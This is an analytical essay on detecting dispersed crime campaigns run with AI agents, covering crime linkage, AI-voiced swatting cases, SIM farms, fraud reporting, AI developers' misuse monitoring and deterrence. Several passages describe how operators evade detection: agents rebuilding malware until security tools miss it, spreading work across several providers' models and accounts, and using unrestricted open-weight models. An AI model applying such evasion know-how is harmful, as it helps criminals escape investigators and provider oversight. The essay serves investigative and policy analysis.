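If five burglaries happen in one city, a cell that is 1, 1.5, 2, 2 and 3 kilometres from them scores 3.0, and a cell ten kilometres from all five scores 0.5. Detectives with a long list of suspects would start with the ones who live near the first cell.

If fifty crimes happen in fifty towns, with about 300 kilometres between any two, a cell one kilometre from the victim in any town scores 1 for that crime and about 0.16 for the other 49 together. The map then has fifty almost equal peaks, each next to a victim. The operator may not live in any of these towns, or may live in another country. The computer will still produce a map, which could send detectives to the wrong places.

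Geographic profiling also can't help police notice a campaign, because they have to know which crimes belong to the series before they can use it to help find the offender.

It is hard to tell how much offenders gain from spreading out their crimes, because police mostly study the offenders they catch. DNA helps because a profile found at two scenes shows that the same person was at both, even if police don't know who it was. In *Are mobile offenders less likely to be caught?*, Lammers and Bernasco (2013) used DNA in this way to compare serial offenders whom Dutch police had identified with others whom they had not. Offenders who struck in many places stayed free longer than those with a small working area, according to the researchers' summary, *Reizende criminelen langer uit handen van de politie* (Bernasco and Lammers, 2013).

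A year later, however, *Are Arrested and Non-Arrested Serial Offenders Different?* (Lammers, 2014) found no large difference between arrested and non-arrested offenders in the average distance between their crimes, and no effect of that distance on how long they stayed free. This result and the earlier one could both be right if the number of places matters more than the distance between them, perhaps because each new place brings in detectives who haven't heard of the other crimes, but this is a guess. All of these offenders also left DNA behind, so the findings may not apply to crimes committed by telephone, which leave none.

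### Comparing how offenders work

Crime linkage means showing that the same offender or group committed separate offences. When there is no DNA or fingerprint, investigators compare behaviour, such as what the offender said, what he took and what he did that the crime didn't require. Comparing behaviour works only if an offender acts much the same way each time and differently from other offenders. Linkage doesn't depend on where the offender lives, so it is the most promising of these methods against a scattered campaign.

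Investigators can also easily miss a link. Practical Homicide's *The "Signature" Aspect in Criminal Investigation* describes a series of murders in Washington State between June and September 1990. Investigators did not connect them at first, because the hair analysis from the first two scenes was late and a more promising suspect had turned up in the second case. Once they had the results and ruled that suspect out, the murders looked like a classic series. The article points out that detectives on a live case don't have hindsight.

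The opposite mistake, linking unrelated crimes, becomes more likely as analysts compare more crimes. Suppose two unrelated crimes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching on the details an analyst compares. Among 20 crimes there are 190 pairs, so a false match is unlikely. Among 1,000 crimes there are 499,500 pairs, so the analyst should expect about 50 false matches. An analyst searching a whole country's crimes therefore needs much more distinctive details than a detective comparing a few local cases.

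AI agents could make both mistakes more common. An agent can tell each victim a different story, so crimes by one operator may look unrelated. Two operators who use the same model may get similar wording from it, so unrelated crimes may look like one campaign. The card thefts of September 2026 and the hacking campaign of October already pose this problem, since they may or may not have had the same operator.

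### Adding up the reports

A campaign spread too thinly for any one police force to notice can still be obvious in the national total. Suppose 1,000 forces each get an average of four reports of some crime a month. If the reports are independent, the standard deviation of a force's monthly count, which measures the size of an ordinary random swing, is 2 (the square root of 4). Now suppose a campaign adds one report to each force's monthly count.

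The extra report is half a standard deviation for each force. A force that averages four reports a month gets five or more in 37% of ordinary months, so no chief would find the extra report unusual.

Nationally, the average is 4,000 reports. The forces' random swings partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √1,000, or about 63. The campaign raises the total to 5,000, about 16 standard deviations above average, which would almost never happen by chance.

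This result relies heavily on the forces' numbers varying independently. But events such as school holidays, a heatwave or a new law can raise or lower crime everywhere at once. If these shared causes alone give the national total a standard deviation of 10%, or 400, adding the random part brings it to √(400² + 63²), or about 405. The excess then shrinks from 16 standard deviations to 2.5. If the swings follow a bell curve, chance produces an excess that large in about one month in 160. An analyst who watches 100 types of crime would therefore get about seven such false alarms a year.

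The 10% is only an illustration, but a cautious analyst would not assume a much smaller figure. In Weisburd's data, New York's recorded crime on street segments fell by almost 70,000 incidents between 2006 and 2012, close to a fifth of the city's yearly average. A national total should vary less than one city's, except when crime rises or falls in all the cities for the same reason.

Incomplete and inconsistent records also make crimes harder to link. Some victims never report the crime, some reports come in late, and forces may file the same crime under different headings. The table adds these problems one at a time, using invented rates.

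| Situation | Extra reports that month | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
| Forces vary independently | 1,000 | about 16 |
| National total also swings by 10% | 1,000 | 2.5 |
| Only 40% of the campaign's victims report it | 400 | 1.0 |
| Half of those reports arrive the next month | 200 | 0.5 |
| A quarter of the rest go under another heading | 150 | 0.4 |

By the last row, the campaign has disappeared from the national figures too.

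Weisburd's data suggest police departments can differ greatly in how they record a crime's location. In Redlands, California, police recorded 33% of crimes at intersections, while in Tel Aviv-Yafo they recorded none. He thinks recording policies explain part of the gap and street layouts may explain some of the rest. His figures also leave out anything that victims did not report or the responding officer did not think worth writing up.

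Analysts can recover much of the lost signal by counting reports by day instead of by month. A crime with 4,000 reports a month has about 133 a day. If the campaign's 1,000 reports all came in on one day, that day's total would be more than eight times the usual number, which is too large an increase for a school holiday to explain.

Police can also count something rarer than the crime. Suppose one ordinary report in 1,000 mentions a certain odd phrase. There would then be about four such reports a month nationwide, and even the 150 in the last row of the table would be unmistakable. This works only if what the caller said is stored in a form that other forces can search, and most crime statistics record only the type of crime.

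### Linkage blindness

The pooled count also requires somebody to pool the reports. The criminologist Steven Egger used the term "linkage blindness" for police forces' failure to see that murders in different places had the same killer. In *Working Definition of Serial Murder and the Reduction of Linkage Blindness* (1984), he blamed the extent of serial murder in the United States partly on an "almost total lack of sharing or coordination of investigative information".

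In a later book, which the true-crime blogger Fisher (2013) quotes, Egger explains that the national police computer system let officers look up wanted people and stolen property but was not meant for sharing leads on unsolved crimes. Homicide detectives who wanted to compare cases relied on informal contacts, usually with others in the same area. By the time Fisher wrote, there was a national databank for serial murder, but he complained that many departments didn't bother to contribute.

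If departments don't share information about murders, they are unlikely to share it about a $400 theft. Filling in the form takes one department's time but mostly benefits whichever department later makes an arrest.

Patchy sharing hinders detection much less in a large campaign than in a short series, though. Suppose each force has a 30% chance of entering its case in a shared database. If a killer has five victims in five places, there is a 47% chance that at least two of the cases are in the database, the minimum for anyone to see a link. A campaign with 1,000 victims in 1,000 towns would have about 300 entries. Agents attract operators because they make this scale possible, but it also gives analysts more cases to compare, provided that the entries contain details that can be matched.

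### Hoax emergency calls as a test

Hoax emergency calls are a good test of how police link scattered crimes, because one person with a telephone could reach many towns long before AI agents existed. Diaz (2026), in *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, reports for NPR that the callers increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. The table compares four campaigns.

| Campaign | Targets | What connected the calls | Time to arrest or charges | Still unproved |
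|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Filion, August 2022 to January 2024 | over 375 calls | online advertisements and recordings, at least in part | about 17 months from the first calls | who made the synthetic-voice calls posted under the name Torswats |
| Purgatory, August 21–25, 2025 | at least 10 universities | a repeated script and online boasting | about eight months to the announcement of charges | which calls the accused made |
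| Vermont, June 2026 | 7 schools | the same script and AI-generated voice | no arrest reported | whether one person or group was responsible |
| Alabama, November 18, 2026 | schools in 5 cities | police forces comparing notes | no arrest announced by the next day | whether the calls had one source |

#### Torswats

In early 2023 an account called Torswats was selling hoax calls on the messaging service Telegram. It posted recordings of calls made in computer-generated voices, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 524*. Reported targets included high schools, private homes, businesses and police departments. The entry does not identify the software that generated the voices.

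Journalists later identified Torswats as Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree* says that he made more than 375 hoax and threat calls in about 17 months, or roughly five a week. He made the calls for fun and money, and advertised his prices online. The announcement doesn't mention the name Torswats or synthetic voices, so it doesn't establish who made the calls in the recordings.

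Filion pleaded guilty to making four calls over nine months, to a high school in Washington State, a college and a religious institution in Florida, and a police dispatch line in Texas. Mapping the calls would not have helped police find Filion, a teenager in California.

Police arrested him in January 2024 on Florida charges over only one call, the threat he had made to the religious institution eight months earlier. The figure of more than 375 calls comes from his plea agreement, and no court has tried the others one by one. The department does not explain how investigators connected the calls. The advertisements and recordings were at least a place to start, because they put together in one account information that police had only in scattered files.

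#### Purgatory

Purgatory was an online group whose members made hoax calls together, and an earlier case involving the group shows why a shared script doesn't identify a caller. WHYY's *‘Purgatory is on the roll again’* describes an indictment of three young men from Virginia, Maryland and Ohio over calls in December 2023 and January 2024. According to the indictment, two of them called the police about the same Delaware high school at about the same time, one from Virginia and the other from Maryland. Afterwards a member of the group chat asked, "What was the script LOL". The group's other alleged targets included an airport in New York, a casino in Ohio and a mobile home in Alabama.

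The Virginian later pleaded guilty. The case involved only a handful of telephone calls, but when the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) announced the plea, it thanked police or sheriffs in Missouri, North Carolina, Massachusetts, Georgia and Alabama, among others, along with five FBI field offices.

In August 2025 the group targeted universities at the start of the academic year. The Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* counts at least ten targets in five days. The first calls came on August 21, about the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga and, four hours later, Villanova University in Pennsylvania. Callers often claimed that a gunman was in the campus library, and several played gunshot sounds. Nearly all the incidents reportedly led to lockdowns and panic, but police found no threat at any campus.

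The repetition made the calls easy to connect. Within days, the nonprofit Global Project Against Hate and Extremism had identified the group Purgatory as the source, after a member using the alias "Gores" bragged about the calls, according to the Miami Herald (2026). In several cases, analysts at the Center for Internet Security observed the calls firsthand and warned the police.

The criminal case took much longer. On April 30, 2026, prosecutors in Pennsylvania announced charges against a juvenile who had described himself as a member of the group. They say in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Charges Announced Against Member of Online Cybercriminal Group “Purgatory”* that he picked the targets at random and had no connection to any of them. Detectives often start by asking who might hold a grudge against the victim, but that question would not have led them to this defendant.

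These are accusations, and the defendant is presumed innocent. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Juvenile charged in Villanova swatting incidents tied to nationwide hoaxes* notes that officials have not said exactly which calls the case covers. The Center for Internet Security's analysts had high confidence that Purgatory members were "very likely" responsible for the ten, but that is a judgement about the group as a whole. News reports mentioned similar calls at two more universities on August 25. By then the story of the gunman in the library had been in the news for days, so a copycat could easily have used it.

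#### Vermont and Alabama

On a Wednesday in June 2026, seven Vermont schools received the same bomb threat in the same garbled, AI-generated voice, VTDigger reports. Schools in Burlington, Newport, Winooski and Montpelier evacuated students, and police found nothing. The connection was clear without statistical analysis because the calls were identical and came on the same day in one small state.

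Jennifer Morrison, Vermont's public safety commissioner, said it was "incredibly likely" that a single person or party was behind the calls, but that she could not say so definitively. The voice and script are good evidence that the calls have a common origin, but weaker evidence of a single caller, because people can copy or sell a recording, and Torswats was already selling calls.

*‘A widespread, multi-jurisdictional hoax’* (Everett, 2026) describes threats that locked down schools in the Alabama cities of Homewood, Hoover, Enterprise, Madison and Auburn on November 18. The Homewood school district said the authorities had identified its threat as an AI call already "used around the country". If so, police may be able to link the Homewood threat to threats against schools in other states, but the link wouldn't show who placed the calls.

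Police in Alabama quickly noticed that hoax threats to schools across the state were connected. The first call came at about 11:45 in the morning. After receiving their own call, Hoover police checked with neighbouring forces and said that other schools might have received similar ones. Auburn's high school locked down at about 2:30, and the city's public safety department called the threat part of a hoax affecting numerous schools across the state. By contrast, the detectives Egger described could go months without learning of a similar murder in the next county.

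But Homewood and Enterprise received bomb threats, while the callers in Hoover and Madison reported armed people in a school parking lot. The calls could have come from one campaign with two scripts or two campaigns on the same day. Only the Homewood call has been publicly described as AI-generated.

#### What a shared date can prove

Schools around Atlanta had locked down over phone threats a week before the Alabama calls, according to *Phone threats prompt temporary lockdowns at metro Atlanta schools* (Croft, 2026). The two incidents may be unrelated, because hoaxes are common enough to fall close together by chance. David Riedman, who runs a database of school shootings, counted 728 hoax calls about American schools in the 2023–24 school year, or about four per school day. Even two calls on the same day in different states may well be a coincidence.

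Several hoaxes in one state on the same day are harder to explain by chance. *Four Wisconsin School Districts Face Same-Day Threats* (IBTimes UK, 2026) covers threats or related disruptions in four districts that October. If independent hoaxes occurred at Riedman's rate and were spread evenly over the 50 states, four would hit the same state on one school day only about once in 70 years nationwide. So the Wisconsin incidents probably had something in common, though not necessarily the caller. Students may have copied each other, or had the same reason to cause trouble that week, when schools were holding homecoming events. Authorities classified only two of the incidents, in Florence and Durand, as hoax emergency calls.

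Riedman's count also suggests that a few people can be responsible for a large share of hoax calls to schools. The calls levelled off after police arrested several serial callers, VTDigger reports, and Riedman later described "a few" a week. Other things may have changed at the same time. Riedman has since stopped counting, so he has no current figure to compare with the AI-voiced calls of 2026.

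### Why other campaigns would be harder to see

Hoax calls are unusually easy to connect. Every call goes straight to the authorities, often on a recorded line, and local news outlets report a school lockdown within the hour. By contrast, many victims of small frauds tell nobody, and those who do may not report the fraud until they see their next bank statement.

The callers also want people to know what they have done. Purgatory's members bragged to each other, and Filion needed customers. A thief who takes $400 from each of 5,000 people has no reason to publicize his crimes, and if his agents vary the story, the victims' accounts may have little in common. Police would then have to link the crimes through records that he and his agents leave with telephone companies, banks and AI providers.

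## What can investigators follow when the map shows nothing?

An operator who never goes near his victims still has to contact them and collect their money. He needs phone numbers, servers, online accounts and somewhere to put the money. Getting a new set for every victim would be a lot of trouble, so operators reuse them. If forty people in forty towns lose money to callers who use the same number, investigators can use it to connect the cases, whatever the callers said. How long this keeps working depends on how easily an AI agent can replace each resource.

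### What operators reuse

Wording is the easiest thing to replace. Some of the hoax callers in the last section repeated a script, which an agent could have rewritten for every call with almost no effort. Invented names, photographs and voices are nearly as easy to replace.

Criminals' software used to be a better clue, because a good program took a long time to build. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations. When security products began to recognise the group's programs, its AI agents rebuilt them until they were no longer detected. Anthropic also warns that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because lone operators now run campaigns that until recently required many skilled people.

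Knowing which AI model an operator used proves little, because many other people use it. An account with the model's developer is far more useful, because it can hold payment details and a history of instructions. But the account may belong to somebody else. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective, stole an organisation's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Records of the key's use would lead investigators first to the organisation it was stolen from.

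A server that hosts fifty fake shops links them all, but agents can rent and set up servers too. According to Europol, operators rent through chains of subletters in several countries and route their traffic through hijacked or rented home internet connections. Police who ask hosting companies for records often get them late or incomplete. Some groups now run their own machines, which leaves police no hosting company to ask but means the group has expensive equipment to lose.

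An agent can easily create a new cryptocurrency wallet for every victim, but the operator eventually has to bring the payments together and spend them, and most cryptocurrencies record every transfer publicly. Many criminals therefore pay mixing services to blend their money with that of other customers, or convert it from one currency to another. A mixer makes each payment harder to follow, but it also gives police a single place to look for many criminals' records. In November 2025, Swiss and German police shut down Cryptomixer, which had mixed more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016, and seized 12 terabytes of data and over €25 million in cryptocurrency.

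Bank accounts and couriers are the hardest to replace, because each needs a person. Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026) describes one of those arrested in Latvia, a man born in 1959, who said he had taken a job with a foreign company and had never met his employer. Police say a criminal group had hired him to collect cash from victims and take it to addresses that one of its members supplied. He may be unable to name anybody, but police can check whether the same addresses turn up in other cases.

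### Joining partial links

If mules last for only one or two transfers, as Herley reported, a campaign that moves 1,000 victims' money separately through banks needs at least 500 mules, and no mule connects more than two victims. But if one victim shares a mule with a second, and the second shares a phone number with a third, investigators can link all three to the same campaign.

Such chains can grow surprisingly quickly. Let c be the average number of other cases with which each case shares something. If the links fall at random among a large number of cases, the share S that ends up in one big cluster satisfies

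S = 1 − e^(−cS).

Suppose each case is linked to c others on average, and the largest cluster contains a share S of the cases. A case stays outside that cluster only if none of its links leads into it, which happens with probability e^(−cS), so S = 1 − e^(−cS). When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0, and the cases form small, separate groups. At c = 1.5 the largest cluster contains 58% of the cases, and at c = 2 it contains 80%. In a campaign with 1,000 victims, c = 2 means that only 0.2% of pairs of cases have anything in common, so an operator who leaves no link between the other 99.8% would still expose most of the campaign.

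The same threshold can also protect him, because an agent only has to reduce reuse enough to bring c below 1. He also benefits when victims don't report the crime. If only 40% of them do, a campaign with c = 2 has 0.8 links per reported case, and the big cluster disappears.

A cluster can also contain unrelated crimes, because criminals who have never met may rent phone numbers from the same supplier. A shared number is therefore stronger evidence of a shared supplier than of a shared operator, though the supplier is sometimes the better target.

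### The SIM farm in Latvia

Many online services send a code to a phone number before they let anyone open an account, so someone who wants thousands of fake accounts needs thousands of numbers. A SIM farm supplies these numbers using SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and let a computer text and call through them.

On October 10, 2025, police in Austria, Estonia, Finland and Latvia raided a SIM farm that had rented phone numbers to criminals across Europe. They arrested seven people and seized at least 1,200 SIM boxes running 40,000 SIM cards. They also searched 26 places, shut down five servers, took over the two websites that advertised the service, and confiscated four luxury cars. Europol describes all seven suspects as Latvian, but The Hacker News' *Europol dismantles SIM farm network* (2025) reports that five were. Infosecurity Magazine's *Criminal SIM Card Supply Network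 Busted by Europol* also lists hundreds of thousands of spare SIM cards seized and about $836,000 frozen in bank and cryptocurrency accounts.

The numbers were registered to people from more than 80 countries. Customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts, or about 1,200 for each active card, though the farm had presumably used up many earlier cards. Most of the frauds involved phishing for email and bank accounts. Europol also links the service to extortion, migrant smuggling and the distribution of child sexual abuse material.

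Investigators attributed more than 1,700 frauds in Austria and 1,500 in Latvia to the network, according to Security Affairs' *SIMCARTEL operation*, or more than 450 known frauds per arrest. Pursuing each fraud separately would have taken some 3,200 investigations, many of them into people abroad. The known frauds are probably a small part of the harm, since they cover only two countries and amount to one for every 15,000 accounts.

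The official accounts differ on what the seven did. Europol presents them as suppliers to other criminals. Eurojust's *Decisive action against various online scams in Austria and Latvia* (2025), from the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, describes a group that defrauded over 3,000 people and also offered its tools to others. If they were mainly suppliers, most of the people who used the numbers remained free after the raids. Expert Insights' *Europol Shuts Down SIM Box Network Linked To Thousands Of Cybercrime Cases* reports that investigators planned to search the seized servers for clues to who the customers were.

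Those customers could also look for another supplier. In late September 2026, police in Riga seized 150 SIM boxes with about 4,450 active cards, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvian police seize 150 devices in SIM-card scheme probe* (2026). They named one suspect and seized about €60,000 in cryptocurrency. Police have not announced any connection with the earlier group. This farm had about a ninth as many cards as the earlier one, and it may have grown by taking on that group's customers or have been running all along.

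Illegal online markets recover in much the same way. In June 2025 police closed Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace with more than 600,000 users. A market called BlackOps opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. But Europol finds that markets now don't last as long and that users trust them less, partly because administrators often disappear with customers' money. After each closure, criminals have to work out again whom they can trust, and AI agents don't make a new marketplace more trustworthy.

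SIM farms are also vulnerable because somebody has to handle the cards. Europol describes associates who travel to countries with loose registration rules, buy cards in bulk and smuggle them to the farms. Phone companies can help investigators find the farms. *VodafoneThree helps police crack down on SIM farms* (Baldock, 2026) describes a British trial in which the company shared intelligence with the National Crime Agency (NCA) and helped it locate and disrupt several operations. In the Riga case, police worked with the security staff of the phone company Tele2.

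### Where the reports go

Investigators can spot a shared phone number only if the victims' reports reach the same place. Since December 4, 2025, fraud victims in England and Wales have reported to Report Fraud, a national service run by the City of London Police. A parliamentary committee called its predecessor, Action Fraud, a "black hole" in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Nation.Cymru's *‘No excuses’ for tech firms as new UK fraud reporting service launched* mentions a newspaper investigation which found that Action Fraud trained its call handlers to assure victims that their cases would be investigated, when most never would be.

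The best figures on what happened to the reports are in the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* (2025), which covers Action Fraud's last full year.

| Year to March 2025 | Fraud offences | Share of recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,225,778 | 100% |
| Referred to a police force | 50,715 | 4.1% |
| Ended in a charge or court summons | 5,530 | 0.5% |

Some of the offences in the last row date from earlier years, because fraud cases take a long time. Victims and businesses reported only 299,046 of the recorded frauds to Action Fraud. Two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance, supplied the rest.

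Referrals had doubled in a year, but this is weaker evidence about fraud policing in general than it seems. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, received 22,998 of the 25,845 extra referrals, and the Home Office mentions a "very large case" sent there. Referrals to all the other forces together rose by 14%. Analysts can put anything from one offence to hundreds into a single package for a force if they think the same people were responsible, so linking the offences in one campaign can change the national figures.

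Analysts refer a fraud only if it offers a viable lead, which is sensible for a force with few fraud detectives. But if they screen reports one at a time before comparing them, they may discard evidence that links cases. A report of a $400 theft that contains only a phone number looks hopeless until the same number appears in thirty others. Report Fraud uses AI to look for connections between cases, which should help. Nation.Cymru reported that from March 2026 specialist officers elsewhere would be able to search the information directly instead of waiting up to two weeks for it.

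The new service is faster. Jarvis (2026), a government minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Report Fraud* that viable cases now took an average of 5.25 days to reach a force, down from 37.25 a year earlier. Speed matters because records get deleted. If a phone company deleted its call records after 30 days, a detective under the old system would typically have asked for them too late. Jarvis had no figures on how many of the cases forces went on to investigate. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) left out its usual chapter on fraud while the police moved to the new system, so it is still unclear whether faster referrals lead to more charges.

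### What AI developers can see

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can see the instructions its customers type. This gives it a view of a campaign that no police force has, because an operator's work on many victims may pass through a few accounts. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds misuse through its own staff and detection tools, partners' tips and public sources, then bans the accounts. It banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware and similar tools.

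More of OpenAI's published cases are about fraud. Its *Scam operations* (2025) covers bans on networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which ran a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia, partly by typing requests into ChatGPT and partly with an automated chatbot.

A third Cambodian case shows what an AI developer can add to police records. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the border city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance and gambling frauds and also posed as the police. Victims' reports would probably have been spread across several countries and categories of crime. OpenAI could see that the same network was behind these schemes. It could also see that the network kept records of workers' debts, fines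 and salary deductions, which suggested forced labour. The operation may have contacted hundreds of people. Its messages mentioned individual victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses or establish their total.

WhatsApp, which carried the messages, noticed the fraud first and tipped off OpenAI, whose tools had helped write them. OpenAI then investigated, banned the accounts, and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. It did not announce any arrests.

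An operator whose account is banned can open another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban. The report also describes offenders increasingly using several companies' models, so that each company sees only part of the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes the same practice and adds that offenders seldom keep to one platform.

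These reports are also a poor guide to how much misuse escapes detection. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are the most notable ones, not typical ones. Neither company can count the operators it missed. An operator who uses twenty accounts to ask for one harmless-looking letter at a time may never stand out.

This monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models that operators run on their own machines. The developer has no log of the instructions, no account to ban and no way to take the model back. According to Europol, criminals also sell models on the dark web that were built without the usual restrictions or altered to remove them. Some operators rent computing power to run such models. The rental company may have payment records, but it has less reason than a developer to examine what its customers do.

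So far, operators have had to accept lower quality in exchange for this privacy, as the error-prone agents in the Acronis case showed. As open-weight models improve, fewer operators will have to make that trade-off, and investigators will have to rely more on phone numbers, money and mistakes. Evidence on operators' own machines, for example, exposed the card thefts of 2026.

### Why a good filter mostly flags innocent people

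One objection to monitoring is that nearly everyone a company watches is innocent. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000,000 accounts belong to criminals, and a filter flags 99% of those accounts and 0.1% of the rest, which would be very good performance for software that judges conversations. The filter would flag 99 criminal accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only 9% of the flagged accounts would belong to criminals.

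The 1,000 innocent people might include crime novelists, bank staff who write training material, and people who paste in a suspicious message to ask whether it is a scam. If the company banned every flagged account, it would punish about ten innocent customers for each criminal. Reviewing each account for 20 minutes first would take one person about nine weeks. With a billion accounts and the same error rate, the filter would wrongly flag a million people.

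A company can improve these odds by adding a second check or narrowing the search. The table compares the options. Of the people who reach the second check, it catches 90% of the criminals and, if its mistakes are independent of the first filter's, wrongly flags 1% of the innocent.

| Method | Criminals flagged | Innocent people flagged | Criminal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter on all 1,000,000 accounts | 99 | about 1,000 | 9% |
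| Second check with independent mistakes | 89 | 10 | 90% |
| Second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 89 | about 500 | 15% |
| One filter on 1,000 accounts tied to reported fraud, 50 of them criminal | about 50 | 1 | 98% |

The second check works well only if it tends to make different mistakes from the first. Two programs that both read the text could easily mistake a novelist's dialogue between two fraudsters for evidence of fraud, but a check on how the customer pays would probably clear the novelist. Human reviewers may also be too ready to agree with the filter if they know it flagged the account.

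Starting from reported crimes gives the cleanest result and leaves the other 999,000 accounts alone, but in this example it misses half of the criminals. OpenAI's investigation in Cambodia began with a tip of this kind.

### Should companies and police share more data?

The British government wants police, banks, phone companies and online platforms to share much more information. The Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026) argues that each holds some of it, and that nobody has all of it in time to act. The government therefore planned to open a £31 million Online Crime Centre in April 2026. Members would pool phone numbers, email addresses, websites and data on criminals' behaviour, then block calls, freeze accounts and take down sites.

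The strategy gives examples of what sharing can do. In January 2026 Nigerian police raided a scam centre within days of identifying its address from Meta's intelligence, and arrested several people. Indian police raided a call centre in July 2025 after working with the NCA, the FBI and Microsoft. Its callers had contacted more than 100 people in Britain, and victims had lost over £390,000. The government picked these successes to support its own policy, but they show that a company's records can lead police to a physical address. More than two-thirds of frauds in Britain have an international element, so a police force working alone will often make little progress.

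The law on sharing data is less settled. A 2025 act made preventing crime and fraud a lawful reason to share it, but the Home Office concedes that uncertainties remain, especially about sharing across borders and between companies. Europol wants governments to make companies keep more consistent records, because investigators often ask for data that no longer exists. That would mean storing more information about everyone, including people not suspected of any crime.

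Sharing also spreads mistakes. A customer whom one bank wrongly suspects can normally go to another, but if every bank receives the warning, he may not be able to open an account anywhere. Five banks' copies of the same flag look like five pieces of evidence but count as only one, like the second check in the table that repeats the first one's errors.

A pooled database is also worth stealing. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations. Governments can misuse such a database by searching it for people they dislike. Anthropic's misuse cases include surveillance systems that users built to identify and monitor dissidents.

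These objections are strongest against searching everyone's conversations and much weaker against sharing a phone number or bank account that several victims have reported. Investigators need these details to link cases, and the details reveal little about anyone else. In the SIM-farm case, investigators could have used the phone numbers to connect thousands of frauds without anyone reading a private message. But a bank account may belong to a money mule who thought the job was honest, and phone companies give old numbers to new customers. Shared entries therefore need an expiry date, and the people they affect need a quick way to challenge them.

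## Does the threat of punishment still deter?

Phone numbers, bank accounts and server logs will lead police to only some operators. The law relies on the threat of punishment to deter the rest. How well this works depends on how likely and how severe the punishment is. AI agents change both, mainly because an operator can finish thousands of crimes before police can arrest him for the first.

### When an offence is worth the risk

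The standard economic model of deterrence comes from a 1968 essay by Gary Becker, reprinted in 1974 as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. In this model, criminals can have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits.

Let Y be the gain from an offence, p the chance of conviction, and f the penalty in money terms. For a prison sentence, f is the earnings the offender loses plus the value he puts on his freedom. With probability 1 − p he keeps Y, and with probability p he is left with Y − f. On average he ends up with

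(1 − p)·Y + p·(Y − f) = Y − p·f.

So the offence pays if Y is greater than the expected penalty, p·f, which was written as e in the earlier rule for when a crime pays. If an offence brings in $100 and the chance of conviction is one in 1,000, the penalty deters the offender only if he considers it worse than losing $100,000.

By this calculation, a 10% chance of losing $1,000 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing $10,000. Governments have a reason to prefer the second, because catching more people takes more police, judges and juries. Becker suggests this may be why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries convicted few offenders but punished them harshly.

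Experienced judges tended to believe that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity. In Becker's model, that is true only if offenders like taking risks, because such offenders mind a rare, heavy penalty less than a frequent, light one with the same average. In *When Brute Force Fails*, a report to the U.S. Department of Justice, the policy scholar Mark Kleiman offers another explanation, which is that people give too little weight to distant consequences and will gamble to avoid a loss.

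### What the evidence says

The judges were largely right, according to the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who reviewed the research in 2013. In a later chapter, *Deterrence*, he concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the U.S. Department of Justice, summarized his review in *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which calls certainty "vastly more powerful" than punishment as a deterrent.

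Nagin relies on five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. Three of them found that a harsher threat made no detectable difference:

- In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors took gun cases to federal court, where sentences were much longer. The threat had no apparent effect on gun homicides.
- In Florida, punishment becomes much harsher at 18, when offenders move to the adult courts. Offending hardly fell at that age.
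- In a national survey, young men who reached the age of majority thought their risk of jail for car theft had risen by 5.2 percentage points, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes.

The fourth study looked at California's "three strikes" law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more in prison for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of a similar group with one such conviction. Nagin considers this a modest effect for such long sentences, and the researchers found that the cost of imprisonment probably far exceeded the benefit.

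The fifth was a randomised experiment with people who owed court fines. Many paid when even a short jail term was imminent and nearly certain. So punishment has to hurt somewhat to deter people, but making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence.

None of these studies included anyone who could commit a thousand crimes in an afternoon. Nagin also thinks arrest deters partly because people lose their jobs and the respect of friends and family. An operator who works alone under a false name may have just as much to lose if police catch him. But he may lose less if he lives in a town where online fraud is a normal way to earn a living.

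### Why the second crime needs its own penalty

A penalty that deters someone from committing a first crime may not deter him from continuing once he has started. In a 1970 essay, reprinted as *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974), the economist George Stigler gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5, and so might as well steal $5,000. Preventing this requires what Stigler called marginal deterrence, meaning that each further crime or dollar stolen adds to the punishment the offender expects.

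Punishing innocent people also weakens marginal deterrence, because they suffer the same penalty as if they had committed the crime. Similarly, if investigators mistakenly blamed an operator for other people's frauds, he could have less to gain by stopping his own.

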